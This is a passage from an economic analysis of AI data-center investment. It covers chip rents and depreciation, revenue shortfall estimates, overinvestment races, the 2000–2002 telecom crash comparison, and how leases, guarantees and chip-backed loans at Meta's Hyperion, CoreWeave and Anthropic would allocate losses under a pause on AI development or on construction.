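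Progress may have sped up this year. OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on how well they predict text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the scores have improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. This doesn't show that efficiency improved seven times faster, because OpenAI may also have used more computing power. The scores also leave out reinforcement learning, a later training stage that, Kaplan explains, teaches models to solve problems and write code.

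Efficiency could rise faster or slower than chip owners expect, but the surprise would be much smaller than the full yearly gain. If they expect all AI work to become six times as efficient in a year and it becomes 16 times as efficient, efficiency is 2.7 times what they planned for. Rents would then be 22 percent below plan at an elasticity of 0.8 and 39 percent above plan at 1.5.

### Rival chips and faster generations

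More efficient software affects nearly every AI chip, but better hardware can strand one supplier's chips while computing as a whole stays valuable. Google has its TPUs, and Amazon makes chips that Anthropic uses to build and run its models. Cerebras and Groq sell inference on hardware they designed, and customers who only want answers may not care which chip produced them.

If a rival chip could do the same inference for half the price, nobody would pay the old rent for an Nvidia chip to do that work once enough of the rival chips were available. In the five-year example, halving the rent from the start reduced the value of a new chip from $75,000 to $23,000. Nvidia's profit margins are large enough that it could respond by cutting the price of its new chips, but this would hurt existing customers who had paid full price, because they would have to compete with newcomers who had paid less.

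A shift from Nvidia's chips to rival chips should take years rather than months. Rival chips often need the same factories and scarce memory as Nvidia's. Customers also have to adapt their software, though AI coding agents are making that easier. And a chip built only for inference can't replace Nvidia's chips in training.

Inference-only chips would also make a pause in training more expensive for the owners of training chips. The owners could switch their chips to inference, but they would earn less from it if cheaper specialized chips already handled most of that work.

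Nvidia's new chips threaten the value of its old ones. If faster releases meant that a new chip in the five-year example lasted only three years, it would be worth $55,000 instead of $75,000, less than the $67,000 it cost. Some of this may already be happening. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic won't renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s. Rented around the clock at September's rate of $4.56 an hour each, those chips would bring in about $2 billion a year, which their owner would have to earn from other customers.

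AI could further shorten the gap between chip generations. Google has used AI for years to help lay out its TPUs. But faster design doesn't speed up manufacturing, and a new chip can't displace old ones until manufacturers have produced it in large numbers.

Some work could also move from data centers to phones and laptops. Translation is a likely candidate. Zhang and colleagues found that older models keep their share of it, and Demirer and colleagues found that people mostly use less capable models for it. Programming, which makes up half of the traffic OpenRouter classifies, still requires models close to the frontier, which are too big for a phone. Data centers also have a cost advantage because they can share each chip among many users, while a phone's chip serves one person and sits idle most of the day. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) notes that the cost of inference falls when a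 chip handles more requests at once and spends less time idle.

### Why older halls are costly to adapt

Each rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws roughly 142 kilowatts, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, compared with 5 to 10 for many traditional racks. An older hall with 1,000 racks of 8 kilowatts each would draw 8 megawatts. The same power would run only 56 of the new racks, so about 94 percent of the rack positions would be empty. The owner would also have to replace most of the wiring that carries power to the racks and install pipes for liquid coolant.

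Van Nieuwerburgh says that many existing data centers would need extensive retrofits, but doesn't say how much they would cost. The cost of a new building is a rough limit on what an owner should spend on a retrofit. On a representative AI campus, the building alone costs $2.2 billion and houses about 167 megawatts of computing equipment, or about $13 million per megawatt. At that rate, a new 8-megawatt hall would cost about $106 million. Spending more than that to retrofit an old hall of the same size would make sense only if the site had a grid connection that would take years to get elsewhere.

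Older halls can extend the lives of older chips. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has rented out A100 chips on contracts that run into 2029, nine years after that generation appeared. A server with eight A100s draws about 6.5 kilowatts, so many traditional racks can power it. If a hall can't take newer chips, its owner has good reason to keep the A100s, because replacing them would also mean rebuilding the hall.

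Companies expect the data halls they are building now to house several generations of chips, but if racks keep getting denser, the wiring and cooling may suit only the first one or two.

| Change | Most exposed | Likely to keep or gain value |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient models, inelastic demand | Owners of all AI chips; chipmakers | Customers |
| Memory-saving methods | Memory makers | Chips whose work was limited by memory, if demand is elastic |
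| Cheaper rival chips | Nvidia and owners of its chips | Rival chipmakers; power connections and most buildings |
| Denser racks | Owners of older halls | Owners of newer halls; old chips that suit old halls |
| Models on personal devices | Data center chips that do simple tasks | Makers of phone and laptop chips |

### When better models make old chips more valuable

So far, *g* has measured how much more of the same work a chip can do. A better model can also make that work more valuable. An hour on an H100 is worth much more if the model running on it writes code that works the first time rather than code a programmer has to redo, even though the chip and the cost of its electricity are the same.

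Suppose a new model makes customers willing to pay *v* times as much for any given amount of AI work. With a fixed number of chips, the price of that work rises by the same factor:

$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} = v \, g^{\,1-1/e}$$

At a demand elasticity of 0.8, a sixfold gain in efficiency reduces a chip's rent by 36 percent. The rent would return to its original level if customers also became willing to pay 57 percent more for the work. A larger increase would leave the chip's owner better off, even though demand is inelastic.

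Customers seem to care more about capability than price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that improving a model version's capability by one standard deviation across models multiplies its market share by about 15. The quality-adjusted price of inference fell 71 percent a year, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell only 17 percent because they kept moving to better models. They took most of the gain as better AI instead of cheaper AI. However, the market-share estimate covers only which models customers choose, not how much more they spend on AI in total.

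Better models that anyone can download may also extend the useful lives of older Nvidia chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that they do so by giving those chips profitable work. It found that the cheapest suitable open model could complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Ornn runs a trading platform for computing and sells data about it, so it benefits from interest in the market for older chips.

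Not every old chip would benefit from a jump in capability, because the best new models may need more memory or faster connections between chips than older hardware has. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, responded to November's fall in rents by saying that prices were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks, and that the falls were mostly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections. SpaceX rents out computing, so Musk has a reason to describe the market favorably, but the distinction makes sense. An owner of scattered older chips might get only simpler work that doesn't need the best models.

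The chip's owner may not receive the extra value either. A lab that rents chips on a five-year contract at a fixed price keeps the gain until the contract ends, and by then new chips may have brought rents back down.

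## What happens if demand for AI falls short

AI chips can lose value if too few customers will pay enough to use them, even if no government restricts them and no better technology replaces them. How much customers must pay depends on what a data center costs, how long its parts last and what return investors want.

### The income a data center needs

An owner spends *C* on an asset that lasts *n* years and wants a return of *d* a year. If the asset earns the same amount every year, that amount must be

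$$R = \frac{C\,d}{1-(1+d)^{-n}}$$

Mortgage payments follow the same formula. Each year's income pays a return on the money still invested and recovers part of the original cost.

The table uses Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, about two-thirds of which is for computing equipment. It assumes a 10 percent return and a 20-year life for the building and power infrastructure.

| Equipment life | Equipment ($27.3 billion) | Building and power ($13.7 billion) | Total needed per year |
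|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $11.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Five years | $7.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Seven years | $5.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $7.2 billion |

Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $0.7 billion a year in running costs at full power, and staff and repairs would add more. Construction could also cost more than Van Nieuwerburgh estimates. Jensen Huang has put it at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. At that price, the five-year requirement would rise to nearly $11 billion.

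Rents in 2026 are high enough to meet these targets. A one-gigawatt data center holds about 420,000 chips, which would bring in about $20 billion in their first year at September's rate for the B200. But if rents fell 29 percent a year, as in the earlier five-year example, the same chips would bring in only $5 billion in their fifth year.

### Counting AI revenue only once

Forecasts from Gartner (2026), a technology advisory firm, imply that AI providers will have spent about $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and 2026. At the same ratio of income to cost, those assets need to earn about $320 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, or about $460 billion if it lasts three.

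Adding up AI companies' revenues overstates the money available to pay for data centers and chips. If a customer pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic spends $60 of it on Google's cloud, and Google spends $30 of that on chips, the three suppliers report $190 of revenue between them, but only $100 came from outside the industry. Most of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data center sales in the October quarter is therefore a cost that the industry has to recover.

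The investor Tunguz, in *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave*, puts current AI revenue at roughly $150 billion a year. Even if data center owners received all of it, that revenue would have to more than double to pay for the assets bought in 2025 and 2026. This comparison is a little harsh, because much of the equipment bought in 2026 isn't running yet, and because hyperscalers also use many of their chips to improve advertising and search, which brings in money that isn't labeled as AI revenue.

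Revenue is also growing very fast. Anthropic's rose 45 percent in one quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). By the end of October, its run rate, which projects the latest sales over a full year, had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*). But a run rate is not a forecast, and Anthropic warns that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

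Estimates of the revenue that AI will need by about 2031 vary widely. Tunguz estimates $1.35 trillion a year. Hart (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030*, reports that the consulting firm Bain puts it above $6 trillion, of which existing kinds of services would bring in only $1.8 trillion. By the formula above, the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects in the United States by 2032 would need about $1.6 trillion a year.

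The estimates may differ partly because they measure money at different points. Only some of what customers pay for AI products reaches the owners of data centers. If owners received 30 percent, customers would have to spend $5.4 trillion for owners to get $1.6 trillion.

### Gartner's estimate of the shortfall

In October 2026, Gartner published the most widely quoted estimate of how far revenue could fall short. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending from 2025 to 2030, with the yearly total approaching $2 trillion by 2030. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover that spending and its financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a shortfall of $4.9 trillion.

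Gartner concludes that more than $3.5 trillion of spending could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, and more than $4 trillion by 2032, if companies keep spending at their current pace. These figures measure exposure rather than expected loss. Owners might have to write these assets down, but an impaired data center can still be worth a good part of what it cost.

The result depends heavily on the 2030 deadline. By then, owners would have to collect $1 trillion more than they had spent, even though they would have bought about a quarter of the assets that same year and the buildings would have decades left. A less strict test assumes that each year's purchases start earning the following year, at the level the formula requires for a 12 percent return. If spending rises each year from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1.85 trillion in 2030, owners need about $3.3 trillion by the end of 2030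 if equipment lasts five years, or $4.1 trillion if it lasts three, before running costs. Gartner's revenue forecast falls between the two, so on this test the industry would roughly break even or fall modestly short, depending on how long chips last.

Revenue is also uncertain. Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own significant infrastructure, because most AI companies rent theirs (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*). But these renters pay the owners, so some of the remaining revenue still reaches data centers. Hong also puts total AI revenue at $4.4 trillion and says that at most 30 percent of it will count toward the infrastructure. That would be only about $1.3 trillion, so the $3.6 trillion must measure something else.

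Gartner's forecast that customers will spend $66 billion in 2027 on renting computing designed for AI already looks too low. Anthropic alone has $70.7 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The definitions probably differ, but the whole market should be larger than one customer's commitments. Gartner also raised its estimate of spending on data center systems in 2030 by 58 percent in a single quarter, to $2.16 trillion, according to the Software Strategies Blog.

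Gartner's warning about neoclouds is more convincing. The firm predicts that over 80 percent of them will stop operating independently by 2030, because they must recover the cost of their chips before the next generation replaces them and they differ little from their competitors.

### A few customers behind the orders

Signed orders seem to contradict the gloomy forecasts. The hyperscalers had a combined backlog (the value of contracts signed but not yet fulfilled) of about $1.7 trillion, up 151 percent in a year, according to Citi figures on the Software Strategies Blog. A backlog is much better evidence of demand than a forecast, provided the customers can pay.

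Much of the money depends on two frontier labs. The Stack reports that the rating agency S&P estimated in July that OpenAI accounted for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog. Anthropic's total commitments have reached $900.9 billion, more than the earlier estimates of its computing bill. That is over half the size of the hyperscalers' backlog, although Anthropic owes some of it to other companies. Neoclouds rely just as heavily on a few customers. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026).

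Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing that it doesn't use, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If revenue stayed at October's run rate, the $70.7 billion due in the first year would take up 87 percent of it. After that, through the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by nearly half from October's level just to cover them. At October's pace of growth that would take about three months, but a lab that lost its lead to a rival could fall short.

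Suppliers also finance some of the demand for their own products. In September 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI to pay for data centers, and OpenAI committed to filling them with millions of Nvidia's chips. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, acknowledged that most of the money would go back to Nvidia. Goldman Sachs estimated that such arrangements could make up as much as 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026). Nvidia has also promised to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, until 2032.

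When Nvidia funds OpenAI's chip orders, those orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders a customer pays for out of its own sales, though the chips are real and OpenAI has users for them. If OpenAI grew more slowly than expected, Nvidia could lose both a buyer and the value of its investment.

Computing can be scarce even when AI revenue falls short, because labs rent chips to train future models and pay for many of them with investors' money. Rents therefore depend on what investors expect AI to earn years from now. S&P warned that demand could reverse if the leading labs stop subsidizing their customers or can't raise outside money. Rents were still high in November 2026, despite the first monthly fall in some contract prices. But companies that supply the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of market value since June, according to Schmedders.

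### Why companies build despite the risk

Each company may fear losing the market to a rival more than it fears spending too much. Imagine four companies competing for a market worth $1 trillion in profit before construction costs. One will win it all, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the group's total spending. With *n* companies and a prize of *V*, each one's best choice, given that the others choose the same way, is to spend

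$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}V$$

Suppose four companies each spend $187.5 billion, or $750 billion in total, competing for a $1 trillion market that only one of them will win. Each has a 25 percent chance of winning and an expected gain of $62.5 billion after costs. If all four spent half as much, their chances would stay the same and each company's expected gain would rise to $156 billion. But if only one company halved its spending, its chance would fall to 14 percent and its expected gain to $49 billion, so none of them wants to cut first. If the market then turned out to be worth only $500 billion, the four would together lose $250 billion, even though each had made a sensible decision.

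In *The AI investment race*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) builds a fuller model of such a contest, including debt and the stakes that AI companies hold in one another. The model uses data from company accounts and disclosed deals. In it, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, which means a third of the investment is excess. Where demand is less elastic, they invest about three times as much as would be best, and the excess rises to two-thirds.

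When demand is inelastic, new capacity reduces customers' total spending, so a company gains from building mainly by taking business from its rivals. The model also predicts that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that racing to commit early with borrowed money makes a bust more likely.

Excess investment of this kind won't necessarily become stranded. An owner who understood the race would have planned for low returns from the start, which lowers *E* in the loss formula. The danger is greatest for owners and lenders who assumed they were backing the winner.

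*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, the rewards for a more skilled AI rise so steeply that companies invest as much as they can afford, and the investment doesn't pay off for most of them.

Zhang and colleagues, however, find that developers invest too little in AI models. They estimate that a small improvement in capability is worth 17 percent more to society than to the developer that pays for it. But they hold rivals' strategies fixed, which leaves out the rival responses that drive overspending in Rungcharoenkitkul's contest. They also study models rather than data centers, and society could benefit from better models while still having more data centers than it needs.

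### When customers arrive late

A company can be right about AI and still lose its investment if customers adopt it later than expected. In May, Gartner (2026) said businesses had little appetite for disruptive changes using AI and preferred small improvements in efficiency. Their technology managers struggled to prove that AI was worth the cost. Gartner still expected spending to grow substantially. If Gartner is right, demand will come late, and the consequences for investors will depend on how long their assets keep their value in the meantime.

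The table shows what the new $67,000 chip in the five-year example is worth if customers are slow to appear.

| What happens to demand | Value of the new chip |
|---|---|
| Rents follow the planned path | $75,000 |
| Rents are half the plan for two years, then return to it | $40,000 |
| Rents are half the plan permanently | $23,000 |
| No customers for two years, then rents return to the plan | $19,000 |

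Waiting two years for customers reduces a chip's value more than a permanent halving of rents, because a chip earns most of its money while it is new. A building that earns the same amount every year for 20 years would lose only about a fifth of its value from the same wait.

Debt makes delay more dangerous. If the chip's owner borrowed 70 percent of the price at 10 percent interest, repayable in equal installments over five years, it would owe about $12,400 a year. If rents were half what the owner had planned, the chip would earn $14,900 after running costs in its first year but only $8,100 in its second. The first year's $2,500 surplus wouldn't cover the second year's $4,300 shortfall, so an owner with no other cash would default just before demand recovered. Whoever bought the chip cheaply from the lender could then profit.

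A long rental contract protects the owner while it lasts. But one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it, according to Schmedders. To make the last two years of payments, CoreWeave will have to find new customers for used chips.

### The telecom crash of 2000–2002

Something similar happened to the companies that built the internet's long-distance networks. In the late 1990s, new regulations, better fiber-optic technology, easy financing and optimistic forecasts of internet traffic led many carriers to lay competing cables. Capital spending by publicly traded American telecom carriers more than doubled in five years and then collapsed, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026).

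| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 1995 | $47 billion |
| 2000 | $121 billion |
| 2002 | $49 billion |

Spending fell 60 percent in two years. The drop matched the fall in chip orders in the earlier example, where the fleet stops growing, and it hurt equipment makers in much the same way. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller carriers failed. WorldCom owed about $41 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, and its bondholders recovered only part of what they had lent.

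By common estimates at the time, more than 90 percent of the installed fiber carried no traffic. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to a cable, so carriers deliberately laid many more strands than they needed at first. There was also less physical duplication than the number of competing networks suggested. Marciniak cites research by Hogendorn, who found that some carriers had leased or swapped capacity on one another's routes rather than owning separate cables.

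Demand for internet traffic kept growing throughout the telecom crash, but there was not yet enough to cover the debts of all the companies that had built for it. Later owners put the cables to use as part of the internet that video and cloud computing rely on. Society kept most of the benefit of the investment, though the original shareholders and lenders bore much of the cost.

A crash is less likely in AI than it was in telecom, because profitable companies with large cash flows are doing much of the building, whereas many of the telecom carriers were new and heavily in debt. AI products also already have paying customers. The protection from large cash flows is weakening, though, because the hyperscalers' capital investments now exceed their operating cash flow. It also doesn't extend to every part of the industry. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, find that sales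 and profits solidly support the largest infrastructure companies, but see signs of a bubble in highly valued private labs and speculative data center projects.

If a crash did come, less of the investment would keep its value than with fiber. Unused fiber costs little to keep and still works decades later, so its next owner could wait for traffic to catch up. In the five-year example, a chip left unused for five years would be nearly worthless. A data center's next owner would then have a building and a grid connection but would have to buy new computers. Of the $41 billion that a gigawatt costs, the $27.3 billion of equipment would lose most of its value, and even the remaining $13.7 billion would keep its value only if the wiring and cooling suited the chips then in use.

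## How leases, guarantees and loans pass the loss on

WorldCom's bondholders lost money because the company failed, even though its cables still worked. An AI data center can have a tenant, an owner, lenders and a guarantor, and the contracts between them determine who bears the loss when the data center falls in value.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta is building Hyperion, a data center campus of about 2 gigawatts, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In 2025, Meta sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital for about $2.5 billion and kept the rest. The joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed about $27 billion toward a total cost of about $30 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Beignet is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own a project and borrow against it. Its lenders can claim the campus and whatever Meta has promised them,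 but not the rest of Meta's business.

Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025) describes the project as buildings and their power, cooling and network connections. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, two gigawatts of buildings and power equipment would cost about $27 billion, so the $30 billion probably doesn't include chips. Filling the campus with computing equipment would cost about another $55 billion. Meta itself would bear any loss on that equipment, unless it leased the chips too.

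Meta has signed five consecutive four-year leases, which run from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal, it can give up part or all of the campus. Beignet would then sell whatever Meta gave up, and under a residual value guarantee, Meta would have to pay the difference if the price fell below an agreed minimum. The guarantee gives lenders much of the security of a 20-year lease, even though Meta can leave earlier if its needs change.

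Schmedders reports that Hyperion has only $1.12 of cash for every $1 it owes in debt payments. The share of its income that it can lose before it misses a payment is

$$1-\frac{1}{1.12}\approx 11\%$$

That margin is thin, but Meta owes the same rent however much AI it sells, so Beignet's income wouldn't change if chip rents halved. The margin matters if Meta stops paying, or if it leaves and Beignet keeps the campus for a new tenant. If that tenant paid a third less than Meta, Beignet would have about 75 cents for every dollar due.

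The rating agency S&P therefore rated the bonds mainly on Meta's promises, at A+, one notch below Meta itself. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, describes the debt as a bond that tracks the credit of the tenant, Meta. Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest, which Meta will pay through its rent, comes to over $5 billion.

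In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). Other companies do the same with leases. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which isn't on their balance sheets.

The investors who ultimately bear the risk can change without anyone at the campus noticing. Slides from Columbia Business School show that funds managed by the bond investor PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of the debt. Schmedders reports that the funds had sold about half of it by late October 2026. Beignet sold the bonds privately and doesn't have to file annual financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so outsiders have little information about the project or who now holds its debt.

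### If Meta leaves, the site is late, or a law forbids its use

Suppose Beignet owes $27 billion when the first lease begins in 2029 and repays it in equal yearly installments over 20 years. It would still owe about $24 billion in 2033, when Meta could first leave. If Meta left and the campus sold for $14 billion, the bondholders would be $10 billion short.

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, told Louisiana's utility regulator in a filing that the sale proceeds would go first to the bondholders and then to Beignet's owners. It said Meta would cover any shortfall in what the bondholders were owed, plus Blue Owl's investment and a profit on it. In this example, Meta would pay the missing $10 billion and the amount due to Blue Owl, so it would bear the loss as the tenant even though it had sold most of the project.

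The investment blogger findvalue23, drawing on S&P's analysis, says in *Study* that Meta's payment under the guarantee is capped. If the shortfall exceeded the cap, Blue Owl would lose money first, and then the bondholders. MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* adds that the guarantee covers only the first 16 years of operation. In the example, Beignet would still owe about $8 billion by 2045, and the lenders might have only Meta's last lease and a 16-year-old campus backing the debt.

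findvalue23 reports that Meta must start paying full rent even if construction runs late, and gets the money back gradually as credits. Meta also covers any costs above 105 percent of the budget. The joint venture would presumably cover overruns below that threshold, up to about $1.5 billion, although according to Columbia Business School's slides, Meta bears all the construction risk. A building moratorium that delayed Hyperion would therefore cost Meta far more than the project's lenders, unless the lease makes an exception for delays caused by governments.

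If a law forbade using the finished campus, Meta might still owe rent, because lenders to a building with a single tenant usually want the rent to be due whatever happens. Meta would then have to pay until the next renewal, when it could leave. Leaving would make its guarantee very expensive, because the law would also discourage buyers. If the law instead ended the lease, and the guarantee didn't cover that, the owners would lose their roughly $3 billion and the bondholders would bear the rest of the loss. The A+ rating suggests that S&P considered this unlikely.

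Most of the proposed pauses would let Meta keep running existing models at Hyperion, so it would have little basis for refusing to pay rent.

### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave, the neocloud, has borrowed heavily to buy chips. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the SEC, shows about $24.9 billion of debt at the end of March and $4.8 billion of shareholders' equity, which is the company's assets minus everything it owes. Its property and equipment were on the books at $36.4 billion, so a fall of about 13 percent in their value would wipe out the equity.

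CoreWeave had an operating loss of $144 million in the quarter, plus net interest expense of $536 million. Its operations still brought in $3 billion of cash, partly because the operating loss includes $1.1 billion of depreciation, which isn't a cash cost. But it had $7.5 billion of debt due within a year and $2.2 billion of unrestricted cash, so it depends on customers continuing to pay and lenders continuing to lend.

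By August, CoreWeave's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" and its backlog had reached $104 billion, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026). The customers behind such a backlog matter more to lenders than the chips do, as the earlier example of a chip bought with a five-year loan shows.

| Time and conditions | Owed on the chip | Value of the chip |
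|---|---|---|
| After one year, normal aging | $39,000 | $44,000 |
| After one year, a pause displaces 40% of chips and rents stay low | $39,000 | $12,000 to $23,000 |
| After one year, a two-year lock on the chip | $39,000 | $9,000 |
| After three years, normal aging | $21,500 | $10,600 |

In the second row, a lender who seized the chip after the owner defaulted would lose $16,000 to $27,000. A customer with a take-or-pay contract, which requires payment even for unused capacity, would prevent that loss by continuing to pay, but would then be overpaying for computing. Microsoft, which provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, could easily afford this. But if a customer that large didn't renew, it would affect most of CoreWeave's business at once.

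One of CoreWeave's loans outlasts the average contract behind it by about 24 months, and the last row shows the risk this creates. If the contract on the example chip ended after three years, the chip would earn only about half of the loan payments due over the remaining two, even without a pause. Lenders can reduce this risk by requiring larger repayments early, and much of the shortfall would disappear if rents stayed as high as they were in 2026.

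These loans are small compared with the buildout. Chicago Booth estimates that specialist computing providers have borrowed about $35 billion secured directly on GPUs and other assets. But Nvidia wants the market to grow. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) describes a $500 billion financing push by Nvidia and explains that project lenders will look for take-or-pay contracts or payments for a fixed amount of capacity.

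### Promises from suppliers and cloud companies

Nvidia has given CoreWeave's lenders some protection through a backstop, a promise by a stronger company or a government to cover another party's obligations. Nvidia promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) dates the original deal to April 2023. The contract's $6.3 billion value is about a quarter of CoreWeave's debt in March 2026 and 6 percent of its August backlog. Nvidia earns that much in about nine days, so it can afford the promise, but the amount may be too small to save CoreWeave if a major customer left.

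Google backs the rent that Fluidstack, a young company that develops and operates data centers, owes to two landlords. One is TeraWulf, which began in bitcoin mining. Quinn Emanuel describes that deal as a $3.2 billion credit backstop. Lenders might hesitate to finance a building for such a young tenant, but they know Google can pay. Google has made a similar promise for Fluidstack's 15-year, $7 billion lease from Hut 8 in Louisiana, where Anthropic will use the computing capacity.

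Anthropic lists Fluidstack as a provider in its share-offering documents and discloses that some of its cloud providers and chip partners have supported the buildout with capital or credit, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack and Fluidstack then missed its rent, the landlord could turn to Google for payment under the guarantee. At the same time, Google could lose some of Anthropic's cloud payments and part of the value of its Anthropic shares. The guarantee protects TeraWulf's and Hut 8's lenders by concentrating more of the risk in Google.

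Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, has similarly backed debt used to buy chips. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle to buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt and that another $4.5 billion has no such support. If Anthropic stopped paying, investors in the unsupported part could recover their money only by selling the racks, which a pause could make difficult.

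Under a separate agreement, Anthropic can pay Broadcom's chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid the notes after five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. Broadcom is therefore both landlord and lender, so if Anthropic failed, Broadcom would have unpaid notes as well as computers to take back.

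### What a pause would do to signed contracts

A contract can deal with a new law in several ways. A change-in-law clause assigns the cost when a law makes the work more expensive or illegal. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from doing what it promised, though many don't excuse payments. A termination clause may simply let one side leave after giving notice.

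Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it, but pays only as they deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Under a pause on AI development, the cloud companies could still deliver, and Anthropic would have to pay for computing it could no longer use for training. Under a moratorium on data center construction, they might be unable to deliver. Anthropic would then owe nothing for the missing capacity, and the cloud companies would be left with the unfinished sites.

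Anthropic's first agreements with SpaceX run until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, or about $45 billion in total. But either side can end them with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's share-offering document quoted by Willison (2026). If a pause made the computing useless, Anthropic could leave after paying less than $4 billion for the notice period, and SpaceX would have to find another customer. Anthropic has since signed more deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion in all, according to Forlini, and the later ones may have different terms.

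| Contract | Who loses if labs must stop training | Who loses if construction must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's lease at Hyperion | Meta | Mostly Meta |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud purchases | Anthropic | The cloud company, on undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic's May 2026 agreements with SpaceX | SpaceX, after 90 days | Nobody, if the capacity is already running |
| CoreWeave's customer contracts, if take-or-pay | The customer, then CoreWeave and its lenders once the contract ends | CoreWeave, on chips it can't install |

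The table assumes that no other clause changes the result. If a contract doesn't address a new law, a court may have to decide whether the law excuses the tenant. American courts have been reluctant to excuse tenants when a building still has some use. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a California car dealer had leased premises for selling new cars shortly before the government restricted their sale because of the war. The dealer left, but the state's supreme court ruled that the rent was still due, because the restrictions hadn't destroyed the lease's whole value and a business signing in 1941 could have foreseen them.

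Both reasons would count against a frontier lab during a pause. The lab could still use the chips for inference, and by late 2026, Congress was openly discussing laws to stop or slow AI development. A ban on running any models would give the lab a much better case.

Most of the clauses aren't public. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including chip prices and the revenue targets that unlock some of Google's funding. An SEC rule allows this for terms that a company treats as confidential and that aren't material to investors. Rijo's summary of the 33 exhibits includes a chip lease and several financing agreements, but not the cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Lenders to private data center projects can presumably read the leases, but the public and regulators trying to estimate the cost of a pause generally can't.

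### What companies tell investors about regulation

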